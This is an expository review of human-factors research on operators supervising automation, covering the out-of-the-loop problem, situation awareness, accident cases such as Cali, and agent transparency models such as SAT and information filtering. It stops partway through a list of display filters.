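# Keeping human operators in the loop: agent transparency and the out-of-the-loop problem in supervised automation

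## What goes wrong when people supervise automation

In supervisory control, a person called the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation carries out the task. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do control room staff at refineries and nuclear plants. Operators tend to notice failures late and to take over badly. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem. One proposed remedy applies to agents, which are automated systems that pursue a goal with some independence by sensing, deciding, and acting or recommending. The remedy, agent transparency, is to design the interface so that the operator can understand the agent's plans, the reasons for them, its performance and its predicted outcomes.

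Supervising delivery drones consists almost entirely of monitoring. In the operation that *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) describes, the system assigns orders and completes deliveries by itself. The pilot in command can essentially only pause the system, which stops further drones from departing, or tell drones to land. Pilots very rarely order a landing. They mostly watch a display of nearby air traffic, with some checks on the weather, to judge whether to pause the system.

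### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of observing a process, acting on it and observing the result. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes someone driving a manual car in city traffic as in the loop, because the driver controls the machine directly. Someone who sets a coffee maker's timer and goes to bed is out of the loop. Someone who sits up all night to supervise the coffee maker, ready to step in if it goes wrong, is on the loop. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, calls being on the loop tricky, whereas staying in the loop is easy for someone who knows the machine and staying out is easy for someone who doesn't need to care what it does.

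Researchers disagree about when an operator is out of the loop. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) uses a scheme in which a driver who watches the road without steering is on the loop, and leaves it only when they stop watching. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count supervising and monitoring as out-of-the-loop work because the operator no longer controls the process in real time. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes might fix most of the problem if it starts when people look away, but if it starts when they stop controlling, even an operator who never looks away can have it.

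*Humanwashing* (2026) separates a control loop, through which a person steers the system, from an information loop, through which the person stays aware of it. It argues that describing a person as "in" or "on" the loop reveals little about who controls what. That seems right, since the drone pilot has plenty of information but only two commands, and "on the loop" conveys neither fact. The out-of-the-loop problem, defined broadly enough for both camps, is a supervising operator's reduced ability to detect a failure, understand the situation and take over, regardless of where the operator was looking.

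### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this happens. Bainbridge began with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate the role. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice monitors the automation and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

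Physical skills decay without use, so an expert process operator who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice again. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. If the output starts to swing after the former expert takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant by the time he takes over.

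Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. This knowledge is hard to learn in a classroom because people develop it by trying things and seeing whether they work. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An operator in control also keeps a mental picture of the current situation, which includes the results of earlier predictions and decisions and takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. Drivers of automated cars face the same problem on a scale of seconds. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver taking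 over from a high level of automation may need about 15 seconds to get the car under control, and as many as 40 before it is fully steady. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds.

In her account, people also do badly at monitoring, the half of the job that sounds easy. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. And if the designers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear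 on what basis.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need human intervention, whereas operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice on the job. Even then, a simulator cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge did not think people could be relied on to handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that these need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

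The paper reports no experiment of its own. Its argument rests partly on studies it cites and partly on experience in industry, such as a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The paper gives good reasons to expect supervisors to fail, but measurements are needed to show how often they fail and which of those reasons matters most.

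### Situation awareness, workload and complacency

The usual measure of what an operator knows is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. For example, a drone pilot at level 1 sees a helicopter's symbol on the traffic display. At level 2, the pilot realises that the helicopter's track crosses a delivery route. At level 3, the pilot expects the helicopter and the next drone to reach the crossing at the same time, in two minutes.

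Endsley uses "situation awareness" to mean a state of knowledge, and calls the process of reaching it situation assessment. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) objects that her model lacks explanatory power because it does not connect one person's awareness with the way information moves through a system of several people and machines. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley cites her own review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which named situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. That figure may mainly reflect how easily the label can be applied, because an investigator who knows how a flight ended can nearly always find something the crew did not know.

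Experiments avoid this by testing awareness before anyone knows the outcome. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks the operator about the current state of the task and compares the answers with the true state. Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students eliminate moving targets on a screen before a deadline, and stopped each ten-minute awareness trial three times to ask what the students perceived, understood and expected. The method needs a simulator that can be paused, and people may learn from the questions what to watch. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids the interruption by having operators rate themselves, including how much attention the situation demanded and how well they understood it, but their ratings can't account for things they never noticed.

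The drone pilots in the Wing evaluation answered more than 92% of such probes correctly, with eighteen probes in each trial. Answers about whether they meant to change the system's status in the next few minutes lowered the scores slightly. These results don't prove that supervisors stay alert. The evaluation left out the order to land, so the pilots could intervene only by pausing departures, and knowing when to do that is very different from rescuing a failing system.

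Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task demands. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own effort, frustration and performance, on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire they usually fill in after the task. Eye tracking collects data throughout the task. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, though they also respond to light. Glances show what the operator looked at and for how long, though not necessarily what they took in.

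Supervising automation can be hard work. Endsley lists several findings that support this, including that pilots reported the same or higher workload in the critical phases of flight and that people rated monitoring itself as demanding. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

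Complacency is checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Kaber and Endsley associate it with trust that the automation will perform flawlessly, and note that it usually appears with highly reliable automation. But an operator who rarely checks an agent that rarely fails may be dividing limited attention sensibly, and a single missed failure does not prove otherwise. To call an operator complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often a sensible person would have checked.

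### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tied these ideas to an actual failure. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored expert knowledge, and varied how much control the operator kept over the decisions. Then the expert system failed, and the operators had to decide for themselves.

Operators who had worked with the automation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on the level of control they had kept. As *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* describes the result, people who become passive processors of information understand a changing situation less well (level 2), even while they remain aware of the low-level facts (level 1).

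This finding suggests that the out-of-the-loop problem is not just a matter of people looking away. It is also why *Humanwashing* interprets Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about an information loop. But the experiment manipulated control and measured both awareness and decision time, so low awareness may have caused the slow decisions, or disengagement may have caused both. The difference matters a great deal for designing a remedy, because if disengagement caused both, an interface could raise an operator's awareness score without making the takeover any faster.

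Endsley and Kiris discuss several causes of the out-of-the-loop problem: poor vigilance and complacency, the shift from active to passive processing, changed feedback, and loss of skill. They concluded that the shift to passive processing most likely caused the drop in awareness in their experiment. Kaber and Endsley explain that an active controller plans, chooses responses and carries them out, while a passive one scans the displays and agrees or disagrees with what somebody else has done. Both may look at the same screen, but only the active controller has to work out what it means for the next action.

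Better information could help with some of these causes much more than others, and most with changed feedback. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it, so that operators don't see the trend until it is beyond control. A display of how much the automation is correcting would reveal some of what it hides. Barshi similarly asks for systems that clearly indicate their current state and the changes they are about to make.

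Complacency is harder to address. Telling operators how reliable an agent is, and when it is working outside its limits, might help them check it about as much as the risk warrants. But they have to look at this information, and Bainbridge doubted that anyone would keep watching a screen about a controller that almost never fails. An alarm removes the need to keep watching, but only for the failures its designers foresaw.

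Transparency might reduce passive processing or increase it, because an explanation of the agent's reasoning could prompt operators to think the problem through or let them avoid doing so. Bainbridge cited memory research in which people remembered material better the more they had processed its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so good that they could take it in without thinking. Transparency can do little about loss of skill, because a display can remind operators which control to use, but timing and touch come from practice.

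### The crash near Cali

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain on approach, killing 159 people. Endsley analyzed how the crew interacted with the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and can fly the plane along it.

The first officer was flying, and the captain was talking to air traffic control and programming the computer. The pilots took a clearance to the Cali radio beacon to mean they could fly straight there. When they entered it that way, the computer dropped an intermediate waypoint, Tulua, from the route. Controllers then offered a different runway and approach, and the crew accepted, so they had to find new charts and reprogram the computer under time pressure. For the new approach they wanted a beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. They entered R, but R stood for Romeo,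 a beacon near Bogotá, in the computer's database, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali.

The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course. They spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, then turned back towards the intended track. The aircraft kept descending the whole time, and the ground proximity warning came too late. Endsley finds that the pilots knew their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close the terrain was, and their display showed the lateral route clearly but not the ground beneath it.

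At Cali, the flight computer worked and flew accurately to the place the crew had entered, so the case differs from that of the failed expert system. The slow step was the same, though. Highly experienced pilots had the facts in front of them but could not quickly tell what the automation was doing, which Endsley classes as a level 2 failure. Several causes contributed. The crew were busy with other tasks and did not monitor the turn, which she counts as complacency and trust. The display did not show them the terrain, a feedback problem that a better display might well have solved. She also describes the crew as fixated on making the automation work when they could have flown the aircraft by hand, and it is much less clear that a better display would have corrected that.

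### The automation conundrum

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) generalises several decades of such research into what it calls the automation conundrum. As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully when needed. Bainbridge's final irony concerned practice, but Endsley's conundrum also involves attention and engagement, so it would apply even to an operator who had just trained in a simulator.

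Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, cites Californian test reports in which Google's self-driving cars, later Waymo's, went 1,244 miles per disengagement (a return to human control) in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. At those rates, a safety driver covering 12,000 miles a year would have taken over about ten times in 2015 and about twice in 2017. Fewer takeovers mean the driver faces less danger, but also gets less practice at taking over and has more reason to relax.

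Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails 100 times a year and its operator misses 20 of those failures. Engineers then cut the failures to 10, and the operator, now less attentive, misses 6. Accidents fall from 20 to 6, even though the operator is three times as likely to miss any given failure. Even if the operator missed all 10, the system would be safer than before, as long as the remaining failures were no worse than the old ones.

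The remaining failures may well be worse, since engineers tend to remove the failures they understand and leave the strange ones to the operator. The conundrum matters most where a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run, assumes that the operator catches a fixed share of failures. On that assumption, an operator who caught 80 of 100 failures last year will catch 8 of 10 this year, but in the invented example the operator catches only 4.

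## The case for showing the agent's plans and reasoning

Poor feedback is the suspected cause of the out-of-the-loop problem that a better interface could most plausibly fix, and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought it was the main cause. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) agreed with Bainbridge that automation isolates operators and may erode their skills, but he blamed equipment that works without showing operators what it is doing, rather than too much automation. He argued that people could stay informed without doing the work themselves.

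### The silent autopilot

In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the plane from swinging to the right until it could no longer correct for the loss. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Another of Norman's cases, which a captain reported in 1987, ended better. The flight engineer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the plane began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been holding the plane level against the growing imbalance without alerting the crew.

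In a thought experiment, Norman supposes that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A human pilot who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have mentioned it, and the captain would have started looking for the cause. Since the captain isn't flying in either case, Norman concludes that the problem was the autopilot's lack of feedback, not the captain's loss of manual control. He planned to run the experiment for real, but the paper includes no results from it.

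He also describes a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 the captain of a commuter plane became incapacitated while landing on Cape Cod, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low, and the captain didn't answer, but he rarely did. The captain was president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. In a United Airlines simulator study where captains pretended to be incapacitated, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

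Norman takes the crash to show that a person can also fall out of the loop when working with a human partner. But the case is awkward for his argument because the first officer had plenty of feedback. The plane was descending too steeply and too fast, and he had noticed that it was low. Norman concedes that in all three cases the information was available but nobody attended to it properly. The autopilots moved the pilots' real control wheels, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen them turn. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer missed the wheel's position again, even though he had read the accident report.

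Norman wanted feedback that people would notice, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build it. He had in mind something like the conversation of a good crew, who mention odd readings before anyone knows what they mean. Any competent programmer could write a warning for a wheel that has turned too far, but the next fault will involve some other system. A program has to work out what the control settings imply if it is to notice that tank 3 is draining when only tank 2 should be, and to catch other faults that nobody has listed. He also warned that existing attempts either left out too much or annoyed the crew with constant comments. He thought designers often left feedback out altogether because the automation works perfectly well without it.

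In a later essay on automated cars, Norman recalled arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors become complacent. This is a different diagnosis, and better feedback may do little to prevent that complacency.

### Seeing into the agent and seeing through it

Agent transparency usually means that people can see the agent's inner workings. Elsewhere in computing, "transparent" often describes a tool that people stop noticing, as a driver looks through the windscreen at the road.

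Norman borrows an example from a paper mill to show why the difference matters. The operators once walked the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. Later they sat above it in a soundproof glass control room and read meters. A display that restored their feel for the paper would let them see through the automation, whereas one that explained the controller's latest decision would let them see into it, but they might still not know what the paper was like.

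Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, ask for some of both under the name observability. An operator should be able to see an agent's current and upcoming actions in the context of the process it controls. A list of the agent's next steps would not be enough, because the operator also has to see how those steps fit what the process is doing. Christoffersen and Woods also call for directability, the ability to redirect the agent smoothly when the operator sees a need to. The delivery drone pilots could watch a great deal but give only two commands, so they had much more observability than directability.

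### What trust should rest on

An operator who can see what an agent is doing still has to decide whether to rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides this decision when the automation is too complex to understand completely. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match trust. For instance, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on.

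Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See mention pilots who failed to intervene as a trusted autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Researchers call inappropriate reliance on automation misuse, and the rejection of capable automation disuse. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add that good trust has resolution, meaning that large changes in the automation's capability lead to large changes in trust, and specificity, meaning that operators trust particular functions. A pilot might reasonably trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a strong crosswind.

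Lee and See say trust should rest on information about the automation's purpose, process and performance. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, explain these with an unmanned vehicle:

- Purpose concerns what the designers meant the automation to do. The operator should know, for example, that the vehicle is looking for threats along a route.
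- Process concerns whether the algorithm suits the task. The vehicle may only watch an area, or it may identify threats within a certain distance.
- Performance covers reliability, predictability and capability, such as the fact that the vehicle does badly in one kind of terrain.

Lee later proposed that displays should show all of this, along with its history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

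### The SAT model

The report's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information an agent's interface can show into three levels. It draws on Lee's factors, Endsley's theory of situation awareness, and Rao and Georgeff's 1995 beliefs-desires-intentions account of agents. In a program of that kind, beliefs are its stored information about the world, desires are the outcomes it works towards, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. These are convenient to display because the software already stores each one separately.

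SAT level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes. One prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles draws a possible route on the map as a dashed line, which turns solid when the operator confirms the plan.

SAT level 2 covers the reasoning behind the agent's actions and the constraints it considered. Chen and colleagues describe a map where a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner, and more opaque if it has the right equipment. When the agent passes over the closest vehicle, the operator can see from its large, faint icon that it lacks the right equipment. This gives operators some of the basis that Bainbridge thought they lacked for judging a computer's decisions.

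SAT level 3 covers what the agent predicts, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the predictions are. Uncertainty is hard to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.01. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers consider ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. For military use, they also advise presenting the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take more risks when thinking about losses. That may be good advice, but it means the designer's wording can influence whether an operator accepts a plan, even when every number on the screen is correct.

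Endsley's levels build on one another, because people use their understanding of a situation to predict how it will develop. The SAT levels are different kinds of information, so an interface can show some without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

### Communication in both directions

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended the model to agents that can learn from the operator, or at least understand what the operator tells them. For example, an agent might plan around three constraints when the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter. If the display shows the agent's reasoning, the operator can spot the mistake. If the operator can also tell the agent to ignore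 that constraint, the agent can make a better plan.

In the Dynamic SAT model, the agent's goals, reasoning and projections keep changing one another. For example, a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign reaches the tree but gets stuck in mud on the way to the sign. Its position no longer matches its projection, so it adopts the new goal of getting out of the mud, which changes the constraints that matter and the outcomes it predicts. The operator can intervene at any point in this cycle to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the projection. This makes directability more precise by specifying which parts of the agent's decision the operator can redirect.

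Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also hope that two-way communication will prevent information overload, since operators could specify what they need. This was still a hypothesis, and they left testing an interface with such controls to a future study. Having to keep correcting an agent also adds to the operator's work.

Joseph Lyons, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposed a model that also includes the person. Lyons and Havig reviewed the model and suggested ways to put it into practice. They say that people and machines need shared awareness and shared intent. One part of the model covers what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings: its purpose, its task, how it reaches decisions, and the conditions it is working in. The other part covers what it should convey about its understanding of the person, including who is responsible for which task and whether the person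 is overloaded. An operator who can see that the robot has the division of labour wrong can correct the robot before each leaves the same task to the other.

### From transparency to performance

According to the theory, transparency improves the joint performance of the operator and the agent by improving the operator's trust. When a designer adds information about the agent to the interface, the operator understands the agent better, and the operator's trust moves closer to what the agent deserves. The operator then makes better decisions about when to use it.

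Chen and colleagues classify the operator's decisions with signal detection theory, which compares what a person decided with what was true. They define the signal as a correct suggestion or action by the agent.

| Agent | Operator | Signal detection term | Use of the agent | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Hit | Proper use | Calibrated |
| Right | Overrides and makes things worse | Miss | Disuse | Distrust |
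| Wrong | Overrides with a correct fix | Correct rejection | Proper disuse | Calibrated |
| Wrong | Accepts | False alarm | Misuse | Overtrust |
| Wrong | Overrides with a wrong fix | Error | Error | Error |

The labels are confusing for anyone used to thinking about alarms. An operator who overlooks an agent's mistake commits a false alarm in this scheme, because the operator treats a bad recommendation as a good one. "Incorrect acceptance" is a clearer name. The bottom row doesn't fit signal detection theory, because there the operator was right to reject the agent's plan but replaced it with another bad one. Information about the agent can help an operator notice a problem, but finding a good replacement depends on the operator's own skill and understanding of the situation, and Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose both.

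If the chain works, greater transparency should lower trust in an unreliable agent. Chen and colleagues say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 60 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 60 correct decisions. A second operator, who can see the agent's reasoning, rejects 30 of the 40 bad recommendations and 5 of the 60 good ones. This operator accepts only 65 recommendations but makes 85 correct decisions.

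Lower trust alone would not have achieved this. A third operator, who has heard that the agent is unreliable and rejects 35 recommendations at random, would on average accept 39 good ones and reject 14 bad ones, for a total of 53 correct decisions. That is fewer than the operator who accepted everything. The second operator did better by telling good recommendations from bad ones, which requires the specificity that Lee and See describe. Operators can use an overall reliability figure to judge how much to trust an agent on average, but they need information about individual recommendations to decide which ones to reject.

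Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an effect that seems to go the other way. They say transparency can raise trust in less reliable automation by revealing when the agent is very uncertain, because operators come to trust it to indicate its limits. Both claims can be true, since an operator who trusts the agent's warnings more may therefore trust some of its recommendations less. So neither a higher nor a lower trust score in an experiment is good evidence that transparency worked, and the researcher has to count the hits and the incorrect acceptances.

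Transparency might also improve decisions without changing how much the operator trusts the agent. An operator who sees that a recommendation depends on old weather data can reject that recommendation and trust the agent as much as before. Any link in the chain can also fail, since the operator may not have time to read the explanation or may misunderstand it. In 2014 the chain was mostly a proposal, and the report ended with a call for experiments, including some on whether the extra information would increase workload.

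### One recommendation at each level

RoboLeader, an agent that US Army researchers built for experiments, recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. Its simplest message contained only the recommendation. A fuller message added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the fullest also included the age of the information, such as one hour. In the example below, only the fog and the one-hour-old report come from RoboLeader, and the rest is made up.

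A convoy on a main road has to reach a depot by noon, and its agent recommends switching to a road along the river. At SAT level 1, the map shows the convoy's position, the depot as its goal and the new route as a dashed line. The operator can tell if the agent has chosen the wrong depot, or if the route crosses a bridge the operator knows is closed. But the operator can't tell whether there is a good reason to leave the main road, and has little besides the agent's past record for judging the recommendation.

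At SAT level 2, the display adds that an hour-old report described dense fog on the main road and that the agent is avoiding roads with poor visibility. If a driver has just radioed that the fog has lifted, the operator can now reject the recommendation. Without the radio call, the report's age is harder to use, since fog can thicken in an hour as easily as it can clear. The operator still doesn't know how much the detour will add to the trip. The agent may also have failed to consider a problem, such as a landslide on the river road. The display lists the constraints the agent used, so the operator would have to notice that one was missing.

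At SAT level 3, the display shows predicted arrival times of 11:50 by the river and 12:30 by the main road. It gives the river route an 80% chance of making the deadline, with a wide margin of error for one stretch where the agent has little recent data. The operator can see that the schedule is tight and where the plan is most likely to go wrong. Once the convoy is moving, the operator can also compare its progress with the prediction and notice early if it falls behind. But if the agent's map omits the landslide and nothing marks that part of the map as doubtful, the display will still show 11:50.

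Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3, which show what the agent proposes and what it expects to happen, may be enough when time is short. In this case, an operator who saw only those levels would miss the old fog report, the easiest error to catch.

Now suppose there was never any fog, and the report came from a faulty sensor. The agent gives fog as its reason, proposes a route that avoids it and predicts a late arrival for anyone who drives through it. These all agree because they depend on the same false report. An operator who sees all three might be more convinced than one who sees only a dashed line.

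### Knowing the agent and knowing the world

The theory's weak point is that Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about a situation, while the SAT levels describe what an interface shows about an agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Endsley's model concerns "global" awareness, whereas theirs concerns what an operator needs to understand the agent's task, logic and predictions. Yet they offer their model as support for awareness of the whole mission environment. An operator could correctly explain why a drone turned left without knowing that there was a helicopter on its right. That operator would get a perfect score if an experimenter asked only about the drone's plans and reasons.

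The report gives a partial answer. In its design for a system that plans missions for several unmanned vehicles, level 1 also includes maps, sensor feeds, weather reports and threat conditions, so that operators can check a plan against the known state of the world. Its design for a robot that accompanies an infantry squad includes icons for information the robot lacks, such as the signal strength in an area it may have to cross. Both ideas would help, but the squad robot can report a gap only if its software can recognise it. The sensor feeds help only if the operator looks at them, and reading explanations leaves less time for that.

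Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An agent with the wrong position can display a sensible route, a good reason for it and an arrival time with high confidence. To catch the error, the crew would have to check the position against something outside the agent, such as a buoy, the water depth or a separate receiver.

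## The case for showing only what the mission requires

A ship's crew reading an agent's reasons for its route is not checking the ship's position against a buoy. Some designers therefore filter information about the agent and its surroundings, showing operators only what is relevant to the mission or the decision at hand. They believe supervisors stay engaged when everything on the display is worth looking at.

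### Limited attention

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) argues that showing people more sensor readings in an emergency can delay the right action, even when a computer can display them with almost no effort. People need time to read them, and taking in too much at once can confuse them. The paper accepts that information requiring no time or effort can't hurt a perfectly rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. It first appeared in 1995 and describes Vista, a system that helped flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control monitor the Space Shuttle's engines.

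If an engine developed a problem during a critical burn, the engineers had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Their old main screen was crowded with data on two large engines and three banks of small thrusters, and Horvitz and Barry thought it burdened engineers, especially trainees, when decisions were urgent.

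In some experiments, people worked more slowly as they were given more information, and faster when irrelevant items were removed. In another study, people surrounded by distractions could reason about no more than two concepts at once. These were laboratory tasks, and an experienced engineer may take in a familiar pattern of readings at a glance, so designers can't infer from these results how many items a control room display can hold.

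*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds. It calls for escalation policies, which set out when an agent must consult a person by weighing the delay and the demand on the person's attention against the risk of an irreversible mistake.

All this supports the claim that clutter slows people down, but the claim about engagement goes further. An operator who has learned that most of a screen doesn't matter may well stop looking at it. But a screen that stays nearly empty for hours gives the operator little to look at, and Bainbridge expected vigilance to fail in those conditions.

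### Explaining before and after the mission

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, makes a related argument in a NATO paper, *Transparency over Time*. People use an agent to avoid doing the whole task themselves. If the agent reports everything it senses, considers and plans, and the operator has to follow it all, the operator takes back the work the agent was supposed to remove. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives this worry some support, reporting that transparency tends to improve awareness and performance but that some versions increase the demands on the operator.

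Miller's remedy is to give much of the explanation before and after the task rather than during it. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a system that defends against small drones. The system proposes ways to stop each drone and can sometimes act on its own. Its display doesn't explain why an option is unavailable, and its automatic actions can confuse operators who don't know what triggers them.

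In the design by Barber and colleagues, training covers what the system is for and how it works. A briefing before each mission covers how the system will approach the task and how its rules apply in that setting. If the rules forbid jamming a drone's radio signal near a hospital, an operator who learned this at the briefing needs only a greyed-out option during the mission, while one who didn't would need a paragraph of explanation. In the debrief, the operator reviews particular moments and corrects any misunderstanding of what the system did. Barber and colleagues planned an experiment to measure the benefits but reported no results.

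A briefing can't cover surprises, and it may go out of date. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate mental model of an agent that learns and changes. Debriefs work best where people can still undo mistakes. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, found that software developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and relied more on reviewing the work afterwards. A developer can often reject bad code before anyone runs it, but a review after the *Royal Majesty* ran aground could only help prevent later accidents.

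### What counts as mission-relevant

A requirement to show "relevant" information is too loose to guide a designer, since almost everything about an agent bears on its mission. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition of transparency from the engineering standard IEEE P7001, which asks for information relevant to the causes of an action or decision. By that definition, the full reasoning behind every turn a drone makes would count as relevant.

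Horvitz and Barry offer a stricter test, which is whether an item would change the operator's best action. Their software works out the best action from all the available data, including data the operator can't see. To value a hidden item, it works out the best action from the displayed data alone, and then again with the item added. If the action stays the same, the item is worth nothing for this decision. If the action changes, the software uses all the data to compare the two:

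$$\text{EVRI}(e) = \text{EU}[A(E+e)] - \text{EU}[A(E)]$$

Here $E$ is the displayed data, $e$ is the hidden item, and $A$ is the best action given the data in brackets. EU is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The result is the expected value of revealed information (EVRI). Another version also accounts for the harm from the delay caused by reading more. An item is mission-relevant if the benefit of seeing it now to the operator's decision outweighs the harm from that delay.

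Software that runs during the mission already has the sensor readings. A designer who fixes the layout in advance doesn't, and has to estimate how often an item will matter. The item earns its place when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the item changes the decision, $L$ is the loss avoided when it does, and $c$ is the cost of reading it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a second of a drone operator's attention is worth $1 and any item takes three seconds to read. The wind speed at the landing site has a 1 in 200 chance of changing the decision to land, and the change would save a $2,000 drone. Showing it saves $10 on average and uses $3 of attention, so it belongs on the display. The agent's reason for choosing one of two similar routes is equally likely to change the choice of route, but the better route saves only $100. Showing the reason saves 50 cents on average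 and uses $3 of attention, so the designer leaves it out. If another drone gets into trouble and each second of attention becomes worth $20, reading the wind speed uses $60 of attention, so the wind speed should wait.

The rule assumes that operators change their decisions for the better. Horvitz and Barry's other measure, the expected value of displayed information, instead predicts what a particular operator would do. To model trainees, they asked instructors to remove the distinctions that trainees didn't know about from the expert model of the engines. They saw more use for this measure in training than in live missions, where they preferred the simpler one because only experts made decisions. Modelling what operators believe and do also takes more engineering work.

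### Five kinds of filter

A display filtered by current goal shows what matters in the present phase of the mission. Vista's designers chose a level of detail for each engine system in each phase, such as a critical burn or coasting in orbit. Filtering this way can hide a problem that affects a different goal. At Cali, the display showed the crew what they needed to follow a route but not the terrain they needed to avoid. The filter also fails when the software has the wrong goal, because it then selects information for that goal.

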